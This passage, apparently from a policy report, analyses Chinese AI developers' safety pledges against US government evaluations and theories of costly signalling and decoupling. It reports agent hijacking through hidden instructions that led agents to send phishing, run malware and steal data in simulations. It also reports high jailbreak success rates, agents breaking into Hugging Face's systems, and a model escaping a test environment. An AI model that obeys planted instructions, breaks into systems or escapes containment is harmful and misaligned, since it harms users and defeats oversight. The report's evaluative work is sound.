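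Graylin proposes a conditional trial removal of a few less sensitive companies, a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, and tests that both countries recognise. He concedes to sceptics that these steps would require little of Beijing and could transfer real capability to China, but he thinks they would also give each side new ways to check on the other. His account of Chinese laboratories helps the sceptics. He says the laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and a company that does only what its regulator requires has little else to offer.

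### What the US government tested

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, two weeks after *Nature* praised the company's openness. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

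Officials ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, not through the company's service, and tried publicly known jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek models gave detailed answers to requests for phishing messages, malware steps and other forbidden help in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model and 8% for the American ones. The two reports may describe different sets of prompts, but both show a large gap.

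CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which it describes as hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. BABL AI reports that R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions, and that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole data in simulations. The ratio alone doesn't show how often any of the models followed the instructions.

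CAISI's jailbreak result is credible because DeepSeek's own results agree with it. DeepSeek had reported in *Nature* that most jailbreaks worked on R1 without the filter that protects the company's own service, and CAISI's method leaves that filter out. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, warned of risks to application developers and consumers. The warning is fair for developers who build products on downloaded weights and for their customers, but the jailbreak figures don't show how DeepSeek's own app would respond.

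The comparison between companies is uneven because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. CAISI must have reached those models through their developers' systems, with whatever protection those systems provide. The fairest match for DeepSeek is gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, the test is strong evidence that an open-weight developer can train a model to be far more resistant than DeepSeek's.

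CAISI's evaluation also compared the models' cost and adoption. CAISI found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, and reported that use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that officials called the Chinese models "adversary AI". This suggests that CAISI was helping American companies to compete as well as measuring risk, but it doesn't invalidate the jailbreak figures, which anyone with the weights could check.

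CAISI found that the Chinese models trailed furthest in software engineering and cybersecurity, and counted this as a shortcoming. That is bad for customers, but it partly counts in DeepSeek's favour, because a model that is worse at hacking is also less useful to criminals. On the charge of recklessness, CAISI's results resemble Anthropic's from earlier that year in showing that R1 had weak safeguards and limited dangerous abilities.

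### Signatories and non-signatories in later tests

CAISI went on to test models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, which had made very different promises.

| Model | Developer's commitments | One of CAISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Industry pledge | Far easier to jailbreak than American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the original industry pledge | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, as a DeepSeek model did |
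| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Industry pledge | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Seoul Commitments and industry pledge | Probably the most capable open-weight model at the time |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the original industry pledge | Scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, more than GLM-5.2 |

A signature made no visible difference to which companies CAISI tested. It seems to have chosen models for their capability and popularity.

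CAISI's tests of Moonshot's models also varied widely in what they measured. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared answers in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic to see how far the model repeated party positions. This tested political content, which Colville considers the dominant part of *anquan*, and a model could do badly on it without helping anyone build a weapon. For Kimi K3, CAISI used ExploitBench, which records how many steps a model completes on the way from a software flaw to a working attack. This is much closer to the severe risks in the Seoul text.

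CAISI took some account of the companies' own work. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it set out to judge the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, using its own tests and Zhipu's published evaluation results. It did not name safety policies as a source. Zhipu had no framework to assess, but CAISI could still have asked whether the company had kept its other Seoul promises, which would have meant judging the developer as well as the model.

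The US government and DeepSeek gave different estimates of how far V4 trailed the US frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that officials tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind, though it was the most capable Chinese model they had examined up to then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek had estimated a lag of three to six months. The difference matters for safety because a shorter lag leaves less time to prepare defences.

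### How American laboratories approached China

Anthropic and OpenAI took little notice of DeepSeek's promises when they complained about the company in 2025. Clark overlooked the industry pledge when he claimed that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to the basics. He praised Shanghai AI Lab after test results were published, so he evidently gave more weight to evidence than to signed pledges.

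OpenAI has argued that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to act against American interests. If that is right, no promise from DeepSeek is reliable, because the Party could override it. OpenAI's head of safety systems was also on the participant list in Singapore, alongside a researcher from a Chinese state-backed laboratory. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument, since a company can exchange research with people whose government it distrusts.

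Western companies also used the signatories' models when it suited them. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, because American models, which were more tightly restricted, had proved less useful for the forensic work.

American politicians gave safety promises less weight after Trump took office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Chinese companies that hoped to earn goodwill in Washington with a safety framework then faced an administration that valued such frameworks less, from any country.

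### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would "require cooperation with China". This was the clearest appeal for Chinese participation by the head of a leading American laboratory. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that he also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips.

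Chinese state media responded within two days, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. On 13 September the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. On 14 September China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to protect American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, and argued that a safety framework without China would not be global. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

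Amodei's words support the charge that the plan would preserve American dominance, because he said he wanted democracies to keep the largest possible lead. If both countries slowed down by the same amount, the leading country would stay ahead. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that Washington has forced on China alone. The complaint about exclusion is weaker, since Amodei had asked for China's cooperation, though he had not offered it equal standing, which is a separate complaint.

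Reuters doesn't report that any of the replies cited Zhipu's Seoul signature or the industry pledge, which would have been an obvious rebuttal to the suggestion that China had to be persuaded to care about safety. The example Guo gave the next day was the government's own AI Safety Governance Framework, so in this dispute Beijing presented safety as the work of the state.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. American officials make a similar argument about Chinese AI.

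The two sides disagreed more about who should set the pace of AI development than about its dangers. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because Beijing sees AI as essential to its sovereignty. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Verification is a harder problem, because without some form of inspection, such as the monitors Anthropic wants, neither country could tell whether the other had slowed down.

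Talks between the US and Chinese governments have had a narrower purpose. When the two countries set up an AI dialogue in 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China. That aim directly affects Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, but its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a wider agenda when he urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

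### Western commentary at the end of 2026

By December at least one Western commentator had become more favourable. Thorbecke (2026) argued in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that leading Chinese companies had become more serious about safety within weeks. Tencent had published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot had reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba had kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

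These steps, especially Tencent's, answer the charge of recklessness more directly than a signature does, because an outside evaluator's published findings are harder to dismiss than a company's general assurances. Thorbecke doesn't report what DeepSeek's assessors found. She attributes the change to the debate abroad, the Party's dislike of anything it can't control, and growing pressure from Chinese officials, who had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. She doesn't mention the Seoul Commitments or the industry pledge.

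She also thinks that Chinese safety research weakens what she calls America's favourite "but-China" argument, that the United States can't slow down because its rival won't. The argument depends on China being indifferent to the risks, but a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University had just tested five leading open-weight models for early signs of loss of control. Still, a company can study a risk and keep racing, as the American laboratories have.

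The governments moved more slowly than the companies. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting had one line on AI, which included a promise to keep it "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke, who calls herself a sceptic, had hoped for more. She expects self-interest on both sides to achieve more than an agreement between leaders.

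## Substance, legitimacy or compliance: the cases compared

Chinese developers broke some of their safety promises and took some precautions they had never promised. Zhipu did not publish the framework it had promised under the Seoul Commitments. Moonshot, which had signed neither the Seoul text nor the original industry pledge, reduced the hacking abilities of one of its models. Whether a company signed a pledge is therefore a poor guide to what it will do, and an even poorer guide to its motives.

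Theories from political science and sociology help to narrow down the motives, because each implies a different pattern in when an organisation makes a commitment, how it words it and what it does afterwards. These theories are about governments, schools and hospitals, so they fit AI companies imperfectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how governments could credibly signal their intentions on AI, and noted that a company's incentives may differ from those of the state where it has its headquarters.

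### Costly signals and cheap talk

If a careful company and a careless one both announce that they take safety seriously, the announcements don't help anyone tell them apart, because either can say so easily. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that the careful company would take but the careless one would find too expensive.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a state's leaders to send a costly signal. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff, and on average they do better by tying their hands. An AI company sinks costs when it delays a finished model, and it ties its hands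 when it publishes a safety threshold, because everyone can then see whether the company keeps to it.

Quek (2020) added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Instalment costs fall due later, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country, and the sender might stop paying them. The Zhipu co-founder's plan to spend 10 billion yuan on interpretability research is a signal of this kind. Reducible costs fall due at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a company that reserved computing time for safety tests would get some value back only by running the tests. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than one with no cost.

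*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can do more than fight or back down, for example by building arms or changing its alliances. In that model, even costless statements by an adversary can change how a state sees the adversary's intentions.

If a Chinese safety commitment was a costly signal, the company should have accepted the burden before anyone forced it to, worded the promise precisely enough for others to detect a breach, and kept it. If it was cheap talk, the promise should be loosely worded and timed to suit a public occasion such as a summit, and the company's behavior should not have changed.

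### Form without practice

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organisations adopt policies and departments that have little effect on their daily work. An organisation with the structures society expects gains legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival. But those structures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In one of their examples, hospitals define their job as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

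Decoupled organisations set vague goals and avoid inspection, which could expose the gap between their policies and their practice. Outsiders often go along with this. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies and trustees tend to accept credentials at face value because that is a more stable arrangement than checking them.

An AI company could decouple by setting up a safety team that has no power to delay a launch. It would probably sign a pledge once respectable developers were expected to have one, and prefer general wording. Companies that signed the same text would behave very differently because the text wouldn't constrain them.

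### Local versions of foreign norms

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya argues that when a norm arrives from another region, local leaders seldom accept or reject it whole. They rework it to fit what they already believe and do, which he calls localisation. For example, rulers in early Southeast Asia borrowed Indian religious and political ideas that strengthened their own authority, and "pruned" them to fit local traditions.

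His modern example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. The first, drawn from the European idea of common security, led ASEAN to set up formal security dialogues and anchor a new security institution for the Asia-Pacific. The second, to loosen its rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, produced only some weak policy instruments.

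A localised safety commitment would be expected to come after the foreign text and borrow its language. Local institutions would draft it, keeping the parts that help them and cutting the parts that threaten how they work. Companies would then change their practices where the borrowed norm fits, and very little elsewhere. Under decoupling, by contrast, even the accepted parts may have no effect.

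### Living with a bad reputation

The recklessness charge also marks out Chinese developers as a group. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) distinguished three ways states respond when others brand them as deviant, and noted that a state can combine them or move from one to another.

- **Recognition:** the state accepts that it broke the norm and reforms. West Germany did this after the Second World War, and Germans eventually helped to change European ideas of how a normal state behaves.
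- **Rejection:** the state accepts the norm but denies breaking it, often by pointing out that its accusers have the same faults. Austria did this in 2000, when the other 14 EU members cut bilateral contacts because a far-right party had joined its government. They restored relations within months.
- **Counter-stigmatisation:** the state treats the mark as a source of pride and presents its accusers as the real offenders. Cuba did this in response to American sanctions.

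States that share the accusers' norms are more likely to seek acceptance, while powerful states can more easily ignore shaming. If a commitment was a response to stigma, it should come after the accusation. A company that accepted the charge would admit specific faults and fix them. One that rejected it would claim to meet the standard already and change little. A company or government that turned the charge back on the accuser would attack the accuser's safety record and promote its own standard.

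### The cases side by side

The table puts the opening section's four questions to each case.

| Case | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of keeping it | Did conduct change? | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's Seoul signature, 2024 | Yes, and Zhipu missed the deadline | High, because a framework could block later releases | No framework by mid-2026 | Foreign governments, later investors |
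| Industry pledge, 2024, and its 2025 successor | Barely, because the wording is general | Low, and similar standards were on the way | Unclear from generic, unchecked disclosures | The industry ministry, business customers, the foreign public |
| Shanghai AI Lab's framework, 2025 | Partly, through published tests | High for a developer that adopted it | The laboratory tested others' models, but no developer is known to have adopted it as policy | Researchers and developers in China and abroad |
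| The state's framework, 2024 to 2026 | Hardly, because regulators can apply it privately | Depends on what regulators ask for | Unclear, though rules on agents followed | Chinese companies, foreign governments |
| DeepSeek's R1 paper, 2025 | Partly, because the results are public but the questions aren't | Some, in time and unflattering figures | More disclosure on R1, but no severe-risk tests published for V4 by mid-2026 | Scientists and developers worldwide |
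| Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, 2026 | Yes for the delay, no for the decision behind it | Two weeks in a fast market | Yes | Security specialists, investors, regulators |
| Company steps reported in December 2026 | Partly, through outside evaluations | Some, including weaker or closed models | Yes | Foreign critics, Chinese officials |

Thresholds for severe risks appear only in texts that do not bind Chinese developers. The companies that sell models either signed a pledge without thresholds or promised thresholds in Seoul but had not published them by late 2025. This is what one would expect if companies were avoiding commitments that would constrain them.

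Anyone could see whether Zhipu published a framework, but its signature could tie the company's hands only if somebody punished a broken promise. Zhipu still listed in Hong Kong, and even advertised the signature in its prospectus. If leaders who send costly signals never bluff, as in Fearon's model, then Zhipu's signature wasn't a costly signal. This inference needs some caution, because Fearon found that his model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

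The industry pledge fits Acharya's account of localisation best. CAICT kept the parts of the Seoul text that suited a ministry promoting AI, added data and infrastructure security, and cut the thresholds and the promise to halt. The pledge also fits decoupling, since its goals are vague and nobody checked what the companies reported. The signatories' results against jailbreaks vary about as much as Meyer and Rowan would expect, although two models from the same company also differed widely. To tell localisation from decoupling, an outsider would have to see whether the signatories' data and infrastructure security improved after December 2024.

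Stigma can't explain the signatures of 2024, which came before R1 and the criticism that followed it. It is more useful for explaining what came afterwards. DeepSeek partly acknowledged the charge of recklessness by publishing its poor jailbreak results, and partly rejected it by presenting them as a weakness of open-source models in general. But DeepSeek was also answering the paper's reviewers, so it may not have had American critics in mind at all.

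Zhipu's reply to the US Entity List was closer to pure rejection, since the company claimed it had always followed the highest safety standards. Chinese officials and state media went further in September 2026 and made the same accusation against American companies. The Chinese companies may have been less combative than their government because they sell models abroad and need foreigners to trust them.

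The clearest changes in conduct came in the second half of 2026, but nobody has shown that the commitments caused them. Tencent's system card, for example, went well beyond the industry pledge, the only one of the two texts it had signed. Such steps impressed Western observers more than signatures had. Clark overlooked the pledge, while Thorbecke gave credit for published evaluations. Quek found something similar in his experiments, where people gave almost no credit for gestures that required little sacrifice.

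### Sincere concern

The best evidence of sincerity is that companies became more careful as their models became more dangerous. A developer that sincerely agreed with Anthropic that R1 added no materially new risk could have seen little need for elaborate safeguards, but would act differently once a model could find thousands of flaws in real software, as Zhipu did. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though it had signed neither text, so it is hard to explain the decision as an attempt to look as if it was keeping a promise.

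Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence letter is also some evidence of substance, because he asked for a ban on a technology that his industry is trying to build.

But fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity also grows as models become more dangerous. Moonshot acted after Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3 escaping a test environment. Sincere concern is also a weak explanation for biology, where Chinese companies had published almost nothing by mid-2026. A developer that worried about pathogens as much as about hacking would presumably have said how it tested its models for that risk.

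### Legitimacy abroad

The signatories of the industry pledge said they wanted the global community's trust, and DeepSeek chose to publish in a British journal with readers worldwide. Foreign approval was also useful at home, since CAICT cited it to its domestic audience. Similarly, the Southeast Asian rulers Acharya describes used imported ideas to strengthen their authority over their subjects.

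If Zhipu mainly wanted foreign approval, though, it passed up the easiest way to get it, which was to publish a framework as loose as Cohere's or Nvidia's. That would have removed the main complaint against it. DeepSeek and Alibaba left the Future of Life Institute's recent questionnaires unanswered, although replying would have taken little effort. The desire for foreign legitimacy explains well why companies joined announcements, but it does little to explain what they neglected afterwards.

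### Alignment with state priorities

Chinese companies have strong reasons to sign a pledge when a ministry's think tank asks them to. Singer notes that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and that the state had announced an $8.2 billion fund for AI investment. A company that hopes for that kind of access or money gains little by refusing a pledge that carries no penalties.

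An earlier Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge accompanied the AIIA recommendations that later shaped regulation, so companies that remembered it could treat the 2024 pledge as advance notice of new standards.

State priorities explain the pledge's content better than they explain who took part. Moonshot and StepFun did not join and faced no publicly known penalty. Zhipu signed the Seoul text although the Chinese government had not adopted the summit's main declaration, and Zhang's call for a ban on superintelligence is hard to reconcile with a state framework that makes innovation the "first priority". These cases would be exceptions to a theory in which the state directs everything, but they are consistent with a looser one, in which companies put most effort into what the state can reward or punish.

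### Commercial trust

Banks, hospitals and telecom companies want to know that a model won't leak their data, go offline or invent an answer, and most of the industry pledge is about these problems. Several signatories sell mainly to businesses. Singer reported in January 2025 that Zhipu ranked third by market share among Chinese providers of language models to businesses. Zhipu also had investors to reassure.

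Commercial pressure for safety is weaker where the harm falls on strangers. A customer loses money if a chatbot misreads a contract, but not if somebody else uses the same model to plan an attack. R1 stayed popular despite publicity about its weak safeguards. Hacking is an exception, because the victims may be the developer's own customers. This could be one reason Chinese companies moved faster on cyber risk than on biological risk.

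These motives overlap less than they might seem to, because they apply to different cases. State priorities and commercial trust explain most of the industry pledge. The Seoul signature owes more to Zhipu's leadership and the company's interest in foreign recognition. The delay of GLM-5.3 is the case most likely to reflect real concern about safety.

### Whether a wish for approval rules out substance

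Critics sometimes take a company's wish for legitimacy as proof that its commitment is empty. The record of companies that made promises to the White House is a useful test of this, because they also signed publicly, faced no penalties for breaking their promises, and wanted governments to trust them at the time.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories, nearly all of them American. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or reports the models' limitations. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

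The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 had little to protect, because companies that mostly don't develop models received the same text.

Scores varied widely among companies that had signed the same text, which suggests that a wish for approval doesn't rule out substance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Politicians and journalists watch these companies most closely, so outside attention may have led them to do more. But they also have more money and started their safety work earlier, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

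Public documents are an imperfect measure of substance, because a company that cares only about its image would be good at publishing them and might score well without doing much. Some indicators are harder to fake. Outsiders can claim a bounty that a company offers for reporting flaws in its AI systems, and users can check whether its tool for recognising images made by its own model works.

The scores also don't show that signing caused any of this conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the promises.

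CAICT did better on this point because it asked the Chinese signatories for reports and published the results. However, the results contained too little information to show that each company had kept all six commitments.

Meyer and Rowan argued that people who take part in ceremony often commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and they did not think ceremony was a fraud. A company might hire a safety researcher to impress investors, for example, and the researcher might then insist on proper tests. Zhipu may be such a case, because three of its staff helped write recommendations far stricter than anything the company had adopted. It isn't clear whether signing the Seoul commitments had anything to do with their work.

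Companies seeking legitimacy may therefore still make a real effort, but the motive affects where that effort goes. They will do more of what their audience notices, so if the audience accepts a signature without asking for the document, they will mainly sign commitments.

### Explaining the silence

The recklessness charge also rests on what Chinese companies have not published. If they ran no tests for severe risks, the charge is largely right. Other explanations are less damaging, though some are more convincing than others.

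**Private testing.** The South China Morning Post's source claimed that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks internally. Colville of the China Media Project, although sceptical of Chinese safety claims, assumes that Chinese AI companies have internal safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues accept that American companies may also have kept promises without publishing proof. A company might keep secret how it protects its weights from theft, or lack permission to reveal what it shared with a government. Anyone who gives American companies the benefit of the doubt on these grounds should do the same for Chinese ones.

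A developer whose private tests went well has an obvious reason to publish the results, so a long silence might suggest that the results were bad or that nobody ran the tests. But people don't always say what would help them. In Trager's model, wars can happen because determined states choose not to communicate their intentions, even though doing so would avoid war. If DeepSeek had reassuring results for R1, it may have made a similar mistake.

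Private testing is still a weak defence for releasing open weights, because outsiders cannot catch what the tests missed before the release becomes permanent.

**Fewer staff and less computing power.** Zhipu's small safety team and limited chip supply may excuse skipping the most demanding tests, but not the lack of a framework, which takes time to write but hardly any computing power. Shortages also don't explain the silence of Alibaba, a very large company. If staff and chips were the main obstacle, the richest Chinese companies should have disclosed far more than the start-ups. By mid-2026 they had not, although Tencent's system card later that year is a sign that money may have started to matter.

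One explanation is that the regulator asks for other things. Developers assign their safety staff to the mandatory content tests because those tests decide whether they can launch. This explains why Chinese models have strong political controls but weak protection against jailbreaks, a combination that neither poverty nor secrecy explains well. It also fits the evidence from the United States, where several companies improved their frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

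Regulation helps explain the companies' silence but is a weak excuse for it, because Chinese law didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing its jailbreak results or Tencent from publishing a system card. The changes of late 2026 came as Chinese officials were writing rules for AI agents and planning a law on the whole life cycle of AI. If companies were mainly waiting for instructions, their disclosures should follow those rules closely, covering agents that resist interruption in detail and pathogens much less until a regulator asks.
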